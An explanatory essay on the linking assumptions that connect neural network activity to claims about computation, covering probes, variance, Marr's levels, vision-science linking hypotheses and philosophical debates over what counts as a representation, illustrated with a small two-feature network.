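# Linking Assumptions Between Neural Representations and Computation

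## Inferring a computation from internal activity

A linking assumption is a premise that connects a fact about the activity inside a system to a claim about the computation it carries out. Researchers who study artificial neural networks constantly need such premises. They can record every number a network produces between input and output, but these recordings alone don't show which properties of the input the network detects, or which of those properties determine its answer. Neuroscientists face the same problem with brains, which they can measure far less completely, and they began arguing about the premises much earlier.

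### Activity, features and computations

An artificial neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The unit's output is called its activation. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the list of activations in one hidden layer for one input is a hidden state. A large language model produces a hidden state at every layer for every token (a word or a piece of a word) it reads, and each hidden state can have thousands of entries.

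A list of *n* numbers is also a point in a space with *n* dimensions, one for each unit. A direction in that space corresponds to a weighted sum of the units, such as 0.6 times the first unit plus 0.8 times the second. The value of that sum for a hidden state is the state's position along the direction. For a single unit, one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Several directions together span a subspace, which can be a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Researchers study directions and subspaces as well as single units because ordinary training does not force a network to give each property its own unit.

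*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) defines terms that separate the measurement from its interpretation. A *feature* is an abstract property of the input that matters to the task, such as whether a sentence contains the words "to be or not to be". Formally, the feature's value is *f(I)*, where *f* is some function and *I* is the input. A *representation* is the pattern of activity that the input produces across the units of all or part of a network. A *computation* is the system's input-output behaviour, described in terms of features. If a vision model correctly labels the shape and colour of objects in images that were not in its training data, it computes shape and colour.

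In their introduction, the same researchers use "computation" slightly more broadly, to include how the system produces its behaviour. Most interpretability researchers care about this broader sense. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models: the function from strings of text to outputs fully describes what a model does, but interpreting the model requires an account of the underlying process.

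A feature's *computational role* is what it contributes to the output once the network has computed its value, regardless of how hard that value was to compute. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of a network with two outputs, one for whether a sentence contains the word "cake" and one for whether the sentence is grammatical. Detecting a word is much easier than checking grammar, but the two features play equivalent roles because both values go straight to an output.

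Lampinen and colleagues define a *feature representation* as the part of the activity that can be predicted from the feature's value. They deliberately did not require the network's behaviour to depend on this part, although many philosophers would. They wanted to follow features throughout training without running a causal test at each point, but they did run such a test on one trained model.

Researchers can also predict a feature from the activity by training a *probe*, which is a small separate model. A feature is *decodable* if a probe can recover it. The *variance explained* by a feature is the share of the variation in activity that its value predicts. A perfectly decodable feature can explain very little variance, because a probe can rely on a small but consistent difference in activity.

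### A two-feature example

A network small enough to check by hand makes these terms concrete. Its input has two features, *a* and *b*. They are independent, and each is −1 or +1 with equal chance. The hidden layer has two units, and the hidden state is (3*a*, *b*). The output is the sign of the second number, which is simply *b*. Only four cases can occur:

| *a* | *b* | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
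| +1 | +1 | (3, 1) | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | (3, −1) | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | (−3, 1) | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | (−3, −1) | −1 |

On a plot of the four hidden states, *a* stands out because states that differ only in *a* are 6 apart, while states that differ only in *b* are 2 apart. The first unit has a variance of 9 and the second has a variance of 1, so *a* accounts for 90% of the total variance. A probe can recover *a* without error by checking the sign of the first unit's value.

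Feature *a* is present and strong, yet it has no computational role. Overwriting the first number with any value leaves the output unchanged, while reversing the sign of the second number always reverses the output.

A real network might represent an unused feature like *a* because the input contains it in a prominent form that earlier layers pass along, or because an earlier stage of training rewarded its use. The example is more extreme than the cases that Lampinen and colleagues studied. In those cases, every feature of interest contributed to an output, and the surprising result was how unequally the features shared the activity.

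### The form of the inference

Suppose a researcher studies a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". The researcher trains a probe on the hidden states of a middle layer, and on new sentences the probe tells singular subjects from plural ones 97% of the time. The researcher concludes that the model uses the number of the subject. Written out in full, the argument has three lines:

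- Observation: a probe can recover the number of the subject from the activity in this layer.
- Linking assumption: if a probe can recover a feature from a network's activity, the network uses that feature.
- Conclusion: the network uses the number of the subject.

The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if both premises are. The observation is usually well supported. The weaker premise is the assumption in the middle line, which people often leave unstated. It cannot hold for every network, because the same argument applied to feature *a* goes from a true observation to a false conclusion.

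The researcher may still be right about the verbs, because a failed linking assumption only removes a reason for the conclusion. The model may well use the number of the subject, and another experiment may show that it does. A hand-built counterexample also does not settle whether the assumption is likely to hold for the networks people actually train, which is an empirical question. Lampinen and colleagues point out that anyone who examines or alters representations to explain or improve a system's computations relies on "linking assumptions" about how representations and computations are connected.

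An assumption can also hold in one setting and fail in another. In the abstract of a 2023 workshop talk, *A rose by any other representation*, Lampinen warned that both representations and computations may shift when the data change. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) lends this some support. Language models often contain a direction that separates factual from non-factual statements, and the paper reports that information represented as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and the reverse. Generic information unrelated to the conversation mostly did not change sides. Anyone who uses such a direction to measure what the model treats as true is therefore assuming that the direction keeps its meaning throughout the conversation, and needs to check that separately.

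### Linking hypotheses in vision science

Vision scientists faced this problem first because they wanted to explain what people see in terms of what nerve cells do. In *Linking Propositions* (1984; reprinted in Noe and Thompson's *Vision and Mind*, 2002), the vision scientist Davida Teller traced the idea to G. E. Müller, who published a set of "psychophysical axioms" in 1896. One axiom was that equal, similar or different sensations correspond to equal, similar or different processes in the brain, and vice versa. Müller's contemporaries could not record from single nerve cells, so they used axioms like this to infer brain processes from what people reported.

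In 1960 the physiologist Giles Brindley argued that a hypothesis about the eye cannot by itself predict what a person will report seeing, because it contains only physical, chemical and anatomical terms. The prediction also needs a statement connecting those terms to reports of sensation, which he called a psychophysical linking hypothesis. The only general hypothesis of this kind he considered secure was that two stimuli must produce indistinguishable sensations if they cause physically indistinguishable signals to travel from the sense organs to the brain.

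Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon (2013) illustrate this with colour in *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods*. The eye has three classes of cone, the receptor cells for daylight vision. If two lights have identical effects on all three classes, they must look the same. The reverse does not follow, because two lights can look the same to someone with central achromatopsia, a loss of colour vision that arises in the brain, even though their effects on the cones differ.

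Brindley's hypothesis applies to artificial networks almost unchanged. If everything that reaches the output passes through one layer, and the later layers involve no randomness, then identical hidden states in that layer must give identical outputs. Different outputs therefore require different hidden states, so if a network outputs *b* correctly, that layer must contain *b* in some form. But the presence of information in the layer doesn't show that the network uses it. In the table above, (3, 1) and (−3, 1) are different states with the same output.

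Brindley's rule was safe but applied to few phenomena. Yellott, Wandell and Cornsweet (1980), in *The beginnings of visual perception*, observed that nearly all the phenomena with generally accepted physiological explanations were losses of information, such as the inability to tell certain lights apart. Brightness was harder to explain. People can say that one light is brighter than another of a different colour, and a physiologist can imagine a channel in the visual system that carries exactly this quantity. But the explanation works only if the observer bases the judgement on that channel alone, and no physical theory guaranteed that. As with *a*, the signal may be present without anything downstream using it.

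Teller was more tolerant than Brindley. She defined a linking proposition as a claim that a particular mapping, or a principle of mapping, holds between perceptual and physiological states, and she proposed to catalogue the ones her colleagues used before rejecting any. She found five families: identity, similarity, mutual exclusivity, simplicity and analogy. For the first four, she separated each proposition from its converse, because one can be true when the other is false. For example, "similar brain states give similar sensations" might be true even if "similar sensations come from similar brain states" is false. She still thought some converses were worth keeping. Physically different lights can look identical, and researchers had used one converse to infer from this, correctly, that the eye has only a few kinds of colour receptor. She recommended accepting a careful version of that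 converse until someone found a counterexample.

Teller worried more about analogy, the habit of treating a physiological measurement as the explanation of a perceptual one because their graphs look alike. Her main example was Mach bands, the illusory bright and dark stripes that people see where a gradual change in brightness begins and ends. Some experimenters had recorded from cells in the cat's retina and found peaks and troughs of firing in about the right places. Teller objected that the retina is only an early stage, so explaining the stripes by retinal firing also requires assuming that every later stage preserves the pattern. She called this assumption the "nothing mucks it up" proviso. The two-feature network violates it because its last step discards *a*.

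She found a related mistake in the term "line detectors", since physiologists had named these cells in visual cortex after the stimulus that made them fire fastest. A cone that responds best to light of 570 nanometres is not a detector of 570-nanometre light, because a brighter light of another wavelength can produce the same response. A researcher who labels a unit in an artificial network by the inputs that excite it most may make the same mistake.

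Teller and her colleague Edward Pugh supposed that some set of neurons, the "bridge locus", forms the immediate basis of visual perception. Movshon (2013), in *Three comments on Teller's “bridge locus”*, replied that the visual cortex is too interconnected for this idea to help much. Anatomists had by then found at least two thirds of the possible connections between its areas, and no single order of processing fits them. Artificial networks are easier in this respect because their final stage is the output, and anyone with the weights can run the path from a hidden state to the output as often as they like, altering the state along the way. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, see this control as a chance to test assumptions that neuroscientists can seldom test directly.

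*Recurrent neural networks as neuro-computational models of human speech recognition* (2025) uses the term "neural linking hypothesis" for a specification of which measurable aspects of a cognitive model predict brain activation. The usual choice is the activity of all the units in one layer, but the researchers averaged over groups of units because electrodes outside the skull pick up whole populations of cells. Even a successful prediction leaves the interpretation open. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a language model's features are useful for predicting brain activity from the much stronger claim that the brain and the model share a candidate computation. Timing, individual words, sound and the capacity of the representation can all contribute to the prediction.

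### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the best-known account of why activity and computation are so loosely tied. Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which one can explain a device that processes information, and used a cash register as the example. At the top is the computational theory, which states what the device computes and why. A cash register adds, and it adds because of what shoppers and shops expect: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the total, paying for two piles separately should not change it either, and returning an item should cancel its price. These conditions define addition. The middle level covers the representation and the algorithm, for instance Arabic numerals and the schoolroom procedure of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware. A child with a pencil may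 follow the same algorithm as the register does. (In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), Marr had counted four levels, with the choice of mechanism separate from its physical realisation.)

Each level allows many choices. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and a machine could add in any of these. The choice matters because each notation makes some information explicit and the rest harder to see. Arabic numerals make it easy to tell whether a number is a power of ten but hard to tell whether it is a power of two, and binary does the reverse. Marr used "representation" to mean a whole formal system of this kind, together with the rules for applying it. Lampinen and colleagues use the word for a pattern of activity, which is closer to the hardware, so a claim about representation in one sense needs further argument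 before it applies to the other.

In the two-feature example, too, different hidden states can produce the same outputs. A network with hidden state (*b*, *a*) that reads its first number, or one with the single hidden number *b*, would give exactly the same outputs as the original. Marr urged "extreme caution" in drawing conclusions about algorithms and representations from physiology, especially before the investigator knows what information the task requires. Interpretability researchers seldom know this beforehand. They know that a language model predicts the next token, but they are trying to find out which features it relies on to do so. They therefore have to reason from activity up to computation, and each step needs a linking assumption.

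### Five assumptions in current use

Much of the present work on the insides of neural networks relies on one or more of the following:

1. If a probe can decode a feature from a network's activity, the network uses that feature.
2. The more of the variance in activity a feature explains, the more important it is to the computation.
3. Networks with similar representations perform similar computations.
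4. A network holds information in a linear format, with each feature along a direction that a weighted sum can read.
5. If an intervention on the activity changes the output, the effect shows the mechanism by which the network normally produces that output.

Some of these assumptions have long been explicit, while others usually go unstated. The link between similarity of activity and similarity of what it produces goes back to Müller's axioms. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) identify the link between variance and importance as a premise of many standard analyses in neuroscience. The assumption that the format is linear is called the linear representation hypothesis, and much interpretability work relies on it without stating it. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a formal version in which the network assigns each concept *C*ᵢ a vector emb(*C*ᵢ), and the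 hidden state is the sum of these vectors, *h* = Σ emb(*C*ᵢ).

The two-feature network is a counterexample to only some of the five assumptions. Decodability and variance both wrongly point to *a*. The assumption of a linear format holds exactly, because the hidden state is *a*(3, 0) + *b*(0, 1). Intervening on the two numbers also gives the right answer.

Researchers usually make several of these assumptions together. A researcher may use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most, to choose a target, and then intervene on that target to see whether it affects the output. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a bias in the first step remains even if the second step is sound. In the two-feature network, a researcher who kept only the top component would keep the first unit, alter it, see no change in the output, and never find *b*.

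## When an internal state counts as a representation

In the two-feature network, the first unit always holds 3*a*, but no later part of the network uses that value. Two researchers can agree on this and still disagree about whether the unit represents *a*, because they define "represents" differently. If any activity that carries information about *a* counts, a probe can establish a representation, but drawing a conclusion about behaviour requires a further premise. If the network must also use the information, that conclusion needs no further premise, but a probe alone can't show that there is a representation.

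### Carrying information

On the encoding-only view, activity represents whatever it reliably carries information about. The standard measure is mutual information. If *H*(*X*) is the entropy of a variable, meaning the average uncertainty about its value, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows *Y*, then

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*).

Feature *a* is equally likely to be −1 or +1, so its entropy is 1 bit. The hidden state determines *a* completely, so it carries 1 bit about *a*, the maximum possible. By this criterion, the network represents *a* and *b* equally well.

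Machine-learning researchers often use the word even more freely. In the podcast episode *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), Rosa Cao remarked that in the computer-science tradition any activation in a deep network counts as a representation, even if nothing downstream uses it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, considers this too liberal to be useful, and cites the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that almost any causal step between input and output would then qualify.

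Mutual information is an awkward criterion for representation, partly because it is symmetric. The grammatical number of a sentence's subject carries as much information about a hidden state as the hidden state carries about the number, yet nobody would say that the number represents the hidden state. Another problem is that information about a feature can't increase along a causal chain, as Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) note in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*. The raw pixels of a photograph therefore carry at least as much information about whether it shows a dog as any layer of a network that recognises dogs.

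*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) describes information as whatever one can learn from the causal history of an event or object. Information in this sense is also always true, whereas a representation may be false. Smoke can't be a false sign of fire, for example, but a map can show a street in the wrong place.

### Use and the possibility of error

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding summarised a stricter standard in 2023. A state *R* represents a property *P* in the context of a task if it meets three criteria:

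- Information: *R* carries information about *P*.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible for *R* to misrepresent *P*.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) applies these criteria to a same-or-different task that psychologists have given to children and other primates. The participant sees two pairs of objects, such as two shapes and two faces, and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one pair matches. A simple algorithm solves the task with two intermediate variables. *B*₁ is 1 if the shapes match and 0 if they don't, *B*₂ is defined the same way for the facial expressions, and the answer is "yes" when *B*₁ equals *B*₂.

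*B*₂ carries perfect information about whether the faces match. The algorithm uses this information, since its answer is reliable only if *B*₂ is right. To show that *B*₂ can misrepresent, Geiger and colleagues imagine two smiling faces and an intervention that sets *B*₂ to 0. *B*₂ then has the value that means "different", and the answer is wrong as long as *B*₁ is correct.

Geiger and colleagues then ask what would represent sameness in a neural network that carries out this algorithm. In a network they built by hand, two hidden units handle the faces. If *x*₃ and *x*₄ are the inputs for the two faces, with 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown, one unit computes max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄) and the other max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃). Both units are 0 when the faces match, and exactly one is 1 when the faces differ. The units track sameness only as a pair, and Geiger and colleagues suggest that the pair inherits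 its content from the variable *B*₂ because it plays the same causal role.

Misrepresentation is harder to establish when a network makes a mistake on its own. Suppose a trained network follows the algorithm except on one odd pair of faces, which differ but put the network into the state it normally enters for matching faces, and it then gives the wrong answer. It seems natural to say that the network misrepresents the pair as the same. But a second algorithm, whose variable means "the same, or else this odd pair", fits the network perfectly. Under that algorithm, the network has correctly represented a strange property. To call the episode an error, a researcher needs a reason to prefer the first algorithm even though it fits less well. Geiger and colleagues offer a few, for example that it is simpler and may predict the network's behaviour better on new inputs, or that a larger system treats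 the wrong answer as something to correct. A researcher can't establish any of these from the activity in a single layer.

The example also shows how much the content of an internal state depends on behaviour outside the test. A child who follows the algorithm and can tell "up" from "down" should also manage the task with shapes and arrows. If she fails, her internal state represented sameness only within some narrower range of objects.

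Feature *a* meets the information criterion but fails the use criterion. Whether it meets the misrepresentation criterion is less clear. If a researcher sets the first unit to −3 when *a* is +1, the unit's value no longer matches the input, but the network makes no mistake as a result. If the researcher sets the second unit to −1 when *b* is +1, the network answers wrongly. So on Harding's criteria, the network represents *b* but not *a*.

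This conclusion applies to one task. Suppose the network had a third input that specified which of the two features to report. The first unit could hold the same numbers as before, but the network would now sometimes use them. Language models perform many tasks, so finding that a model doesn't use a feature on one set of prompts doesn't show that it never does.

Some philosophers think a use requirement is too strict. In Middlebrooks's discussion, Edouard Machery said that a map of Paris buried in his garden and never used again would still be a map of Paris. Yetman's version allows for this view because it treats four conditions as jointly sufficient and stays neutral on whether any of them is necessary. The conditions are that the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state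 plays a causal part in that behaviour. Feature *a* does not meet them. This does not rule it out as a representation, but the case for calling it one has to rest on other grounds.

Yetman's conditions do not require misrepresentation or success. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, partly because of the map. Yetman thinks it is obviously false that this person has no map.

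### Decodability with a causal test

In a 2022 paper on putting representations to use, Cao argued that if a state represents something, changing it should change the behaviour downstream, and should do so "in intelligible ways relating to the putative content" (quoted in Yetman). The second condition matters because almost any large enough change to a network will change its output. If a direction in a language model represents whether the subject is singular or plural, then moving the hidden state from singular to plural should turn "is" into "are". If it produces gibberish instead, the direction affects the output, but not in the way we would expect from its supposed content.

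The philosopher Frances Egan, another of Middlebrooks's guests, drew on Cao's paper to point out that a long, tangled causal process runs from a fly to the tongue of the frog that catches it. Saying that some state in the frog's brain represents the fly picks out the part of this process that matters for explaining how the frog catches its prey. On this view, whether to speak of a representation depends partly on what the researcher wants to explain.

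Ben Baker, Benjamin Lansdell and Konrad Kording also combined information with use in a 2022 paper on neuroscience, which Pohl and colleagues cite when they say that a representation should carry information that the brain uses. Pohl and colleagues divide the evidence for a representation into four dimensions. If *s* is the feature of interest, *n* stands for other features and *r* is the neural response, these are:

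- Sensitivity, *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*s*): how much of the uncertainty about the feature the response removes.
- Specificity, *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*r*): how much of the variability of the response the feature accounts for.
- Invariance, 1 − *I*(*n*; *r*|*s*) / *H*(*r*|*s*): whether the response ignores the other features when *s* stays fixed.
- Functionality: whether later processes use the response as a source of information about the feature.

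The first three range from 0 to 1. Functionality has no such formula because it is a causal property, which statistical dependence isn't enough to establish. The best evidence for it comes from experiments like one by Salzman and colleagues in 1990, which found that stimulating neurons with a preferred direction of motion biased behavioural reports towards that direction.

In the two-feature network, these measures come out as follows:

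| Activity | Feature | Sensitivity | Specificity | Functional? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both units | *a* | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| Both units | *b* | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| First unit | *a* | 1 | 1 | No |
| Second unit | *b* | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The two features, *a* and *b*, tie on sensitivity, specificity and invariance, and differ only in functionality. Invariance is 0 for the two units together, because once one feature is fixed, the other accounts for all the remaining variation. For a single unit, the formula gives 0/0, because nothing varies once the unit's own feature is fixed. The factor of 3 that gives *a* 90% of the variance has no effect on sensitivity, specificity or invariance, because entropy depends on how often the states occur, not on how far apart they are.

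Pohl and colleagues describe a similar case in which a participant looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. Activity from the brain area that represents ripeness spills over into a neighbouring area that plays no part in the decision. The neighbouring area carries information about ripeness, and its activity even predicts whether the participant will eat the apple, because the activity and the decision have a common cause. The same could happen with *a*. If *a* and *b* had the same value in 90% of inputs, the sign of the first unit would predict the network's output 90% of the time without affecting it.

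Pohl and colleagues did not design their framework to settle what a representation is, and they set no minimum score for a response to qualify as one. They expect strong evidence to come from many studies that together cover all four dimensions. For *a*, the framework gives a profile with one dimension blank rather than a yes-or-no answer.

### How researchers apply the word

In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) surveyed researchers to find out what scientists mean by "representation". They sent 14,338 recruitment emails, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised on blogs, mailing lists and social media. In total, 736 people completed the survey, but the analysis included only neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers, and left out, for example, anyone who could not say what the study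 had been about.

Participants read short descriptions of experiments in which a neuron or brain area responded to pictures such as faces. They then rated six ways of describing the response on a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). Three of the descriptions implied that the response stood for something (it represents the stimulus, is about it or identifies it), two were causal (it responds to the stimulus or processes it), and one was that it carries information about the stimulus. Four studies varied the details:

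| What the study varied or described | Result for "represents" |
|---|---|
| A single neuron or a whole brain area | Little difference |
| A response to faces only, or to faces and houses | Psychologists agreed more when the area responded only to faces; no clear effect for neuroscientists |
| A bare correlation, or an area embedded in a wider network | No detectable effect |
| An area for faces that responds once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to reject "misrepresents" |

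A very large majority of respondents said that cognition involves representations. But when neuroscientists and psychologists were asked whether a particular response represented its stimulus, their average answer in the first study was "neither agree nor disagree", and their answers clustered around that midpoint rather than splitting into two camps. They were much more willing to say that the brain responded to the stimulus or processed it.

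The last two studies correspond roughly to Harding's criteria of use and misrepresentation, and neither criterion seems to guide how scientists apply the word. But I would not draw strong conclusions from the result on use.

Participants read how the area was connected, but they did not read that disabling it would stop anyone recognising faces. Such an intervention would have been stronger evidence of use.

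Favela and Machery also point out that "function" has two meanings. In the causal sense, which their study used, a part's function is what it contributes to a larger system. In the historical sense, it is whatever explains why the part exists. Feature *a* has no causal function. But if an earlier stage of training rewarded the network for reading *a*, the first unit might have a historical function, even though nothing reads it any longer.

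Favela and Machery concluded that the concept of representation may be too imprecise for the way scientists use it, and that scientists might have to reform or drop it. In a commentary of the same title, Richmond (2023) accepted the data but not the conclusion, which follows only if the concept is meant to sort brain activity into representations and everything else. Scientists model traffic with fluid mechanics without having to decide whether traffic is a fluid. A survey that asked them to rate "the traffic is a fluid" would not show how the concept helps them. Richmond proposed testing instead what scientists can predict or explain by describing something as a representation. He also suspected that respondents may hedge when they know philosophers are asking.

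Cao defends variety for a different reason. She sees nothing wrong with each of neuroscience's many subcultures using "representation" in its own way, provided that nobody switches between uses and claims an explanation that the evidence does not support. Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, was put off by their term "mainstream representationalism", since a word's wide use does not show what theoretical commitments come with it. The neuroscientist John Krakauer is much less tolerant, and in *Where did real representations go* he calls deliberate imprecision a sad fate for such an important concept. He would reserve the word for conscious, overt use, as when someone draws a map from memory. By that standard, the two-feature network represents neither *a* nor *b*.

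### The case for doing without representations

Favela would rather get rid of the word "representation", as chemists got rid of phlogiston. The survey gives this proposal some support, because neuroscientists already accept causal and informational descriptions that could replace the term. They also have mathematical tools that describe how neural activity changes over time without assigning it any content. Some behaviour may not need internal stand-ins. A reflex links a stimulus directly to a response, and an animal can control some quantities through continuous feedback between perception and action. Hipólito (2024), in *Representation Crisis*, notes that cognitive psychology took much of its vocabulary of inputs, outputs and information processing from mid-twentieth-century computer science. This is a reason to ask whether the vocabulary suits brains.

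The word "representation" can also make an ordinary correlation sound like an explanation. Krakauer observed that Charles Sherrington's classic work on the stretch reflex hardly used the word, while researchers who find the same kind of correlation in the prefrontal cortex readily say that neurons represent something. He attributed this to the more cognitive tasks in the prefrontal experiments. Machery replied that researchers could check the pattern by analysing the text of published papers.

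The word "representation" has made some disputes harder to settle. Brain scans show that areas for movement and perception are sometimes active when people use concepts. Some researchers take this activity to be part of the conceptual representation, and others consider it incidental. Favela and Machery point out that the two sides are unlikely to agree without a clearer idea of what a representation is. The disagreement resembles the one over *a*, except that researchers cannot overwrite a brain area as precisely as they can a unit in an artificial network.

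The sceptics are right that the two-feature network can be described completely without the word "representation". The output is the sign of the second unit, and the first unit has no effect. Representations are harder to do without when a system behaves the same way under many different conditions. Yetman borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a squirrel reaches a bird feeder by whatever route is available. A purely physical explanation would differ for every route, while an explanation in terms of the squirrel's goal and its sense of where things are covers all of them. Lee and Calder (2023) defend a related account based on map-like representations against a range of objections.

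A sceptic can still restate most claims about artificial networks without the word "represents". "This direction represents number" becomes "this direction carries information about number, and changing it changes the verb accordingly". The second version separates two claims that need different evidence. But it leaves out the idea that the network can get something wrong internally, and Egan thinks that assessing accuracy is one of the main reasons for speaking of representations.

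### Leaving use out of a working definition

Lampinen and colleagues' definition of a feature representation is close to the encoding-only view. It doesn't require that the representation be used, so they didn't need to run a causal test at every point in training.

The definition also suited their question, which was whether features with equivalent computational roles take up similar shares of the activity. To answer it, they had to measure each feature's share without reference to its role. If they had counted only activity that the network uses, they would have had to separate that activity from the rest first, and the definition itself might have removed some of the mismatch they were looking for.

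The drawback is that the definition admits features like *a*. Lampinen and colleagues guarded against this in one trained model by running a separate causal test on it. For their other models, the main safeguard is the design of the tasks, in which every feature of interest contributed to an output. Researchers who study a language model trained on ordinary text have no guarantee that the features they look for contribute to its output.

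## What the accuracy of a probe shows

Most claims that a network represents a feature begin with a probe that predicts the feature well. A researcher has to make the first of the five linking assumptions to conclude from this that the network uses the feature. Both information theory and experiments give reasons to doubt that assumption.

### How researchers train a probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls the network under study the original model, to distinguish it from the probe. To test whether a middle layer of a language model contains the number of a sentence's subject, as in the earlier example, a researcher follows five steps:

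1. Run the model on a few thousand sentences and save the hidden state *h* in that layer just before the verb.
2. Label each hidden state "singular" or "plural".
3. Train the probe on most of the labelled states, without changing the original model.
4. Measure how often the probe is right on the remaining states.
5. Compare this accuracy with a baseline.

A linear probe computes *ẑ* = softmax(*Wh* + *c*), where *W* is a table of weights, *c* is a list of constants, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the feature has only two values, the probe needs just one direction *w* and one constant *c*, and it predicts +1 when *w*·*h* + *c* is positive and −1 otherwise. In the two-feature network with *c* = 0, *w* = (1, 0) perfectly recovers *a* and *w* = (0, 1) perfectly recovers *b*. A nonlinear probe is usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural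 network with one or two hidden layers.

A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. Belinkov asks whether 87.8% is high or low. If 90% of the test sentences have singular subjects, a probe with that accuracy does worse than always guessing "singular". Researchers also look for an upper limit, such as human performance or the accuracy of a model built specifically to predict the feature from the text.

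Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed linear probes for vision models in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared the probes to thermometers placed at different points in a network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) instead compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

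### Why the presence of information distinguishes so little

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed three vision-language models computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects and asked for a one-word answer to whether a particular object, such as a blue sphere, was in the image. Linear probes recovered almost everything about the scene from the models' hidden states with near-ceiling accuracy, including the colours and number of background objects, which the question never mentioned. Only the position of the target object was harder to predict. The probes' accuracy does not show which of these attributes affected the answer.

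Information theory suggests that this is what we should expect. Let *T* be a feature, *S* the input sentence and *R* the network's activity. The network computes *R* from *S*, and information can't increase along a causal chain, a rule called the data processing inequality. So

*I*(*T*; *S*) ≥ *I*(*T*; *R*).

Now suppose that no two sentences produce the same activity. Each value of *R* then corresponds to only one sentence, so *S* is also a function of *R*. Applying the inequality in the other direction gives *I*(*T*; *R*) ≥ *I*(*T*; *S*), so the two quantities are equal. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used this argument to show that the activity of the language model BERT contains exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does.

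Pimentel and colleagues assumed that each sentence produces unique activity, because an exact coincidence is extremely unlikely in a continuous space. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a similar claim for decoder-only transformers, the architecture of most current language models. If the initial weights come from a continuous random distribution and the network's components are smooth enough, then with probability one, different prompts give different hidden states at the last token. Any finite amount of ordinary training preserves this property. Coarse rounding could break it, but the researchers found no two prompts with the same hidden state in billions of comparisons across six language models. They also recovered exact prompts from a layer's hidden states, using an algorithm that goes through the positions in order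 and tries tokens at each one until it reproduces the observed state.

The last hidden state of such a model therefore determines every fact about the prompt's wording, including whether it has an odd number of commas. The model is unlikely to use all of these facts. *Before the Choice* (2026) sensibly concludes that hidden states hold no knowledge beyond the input, so researchers should study how a network organises the information and whether it uses it.

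Pimentel and colleagues also concluded that researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex, because any probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information and a more accurate probe gives a tighter one. This follows if the goal is to estimate mutual information. But their own theorem gives little reason to pursue that goal, because a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the network, only about language. They acknowledged this and urged researchers to define "ease of extraction" instead.

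### When the probe computes the feature

The hidden state (3*a*, *b*) also loses no information about the input, since it takes a different value for each of the four inputs. A linear probe can perfectly learn fourteen of the sixteen ways to label these inputs with +1 or −1, although the network's output matches only one.

The two exceptions are the product *ab* and its opposite. The product is +1 when *a* and *b* agree and −1 when they differ. To get all four cases right, a linear probe with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ would need

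- 3*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *c* > 0 and −3*w*₁ − *w*₂ + *c* > 0 for the two cases that agree, and
- 3*w*₁ − *w*₂ + *c* < 0 and −3*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *c* < 0 for the two that differ.

Adding the first pair gives *c* > 0, and adding the second gives *c* < 0, so no linear probe can get all four cases right. A linear probe can get at most three right, for instance by predicting +1 only when both features are +1. A quadratic probe, which can multiply the two numbers, gets all four right because 3*a* × *b* = 3*ab*.

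The probe multiplies *a* by *b*, and the network never does. Testing on held-out data can reveal that a probe has memorised chance patterns in its training set, but not that it has learned to compute the feature itself, because a correct rule also works on new inputs.

Using only linear probes would rule out *ab* but not *a*, which a linear probe reads perfectly even though the network ignores it. The remedies below mostly address how capable the probe is, so they help more with the first problem than with the second.

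### Untrained networks as a baseline

Training the same probe on a network with random weights gives a baseline for judging its accuracy. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on 32 binary inputs to produce two outputs, one of which was the value of a particular input. Before the networks were trained, a linear probe could recover that value from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy, because random weights mix the inputs but usually preserve the information in them.

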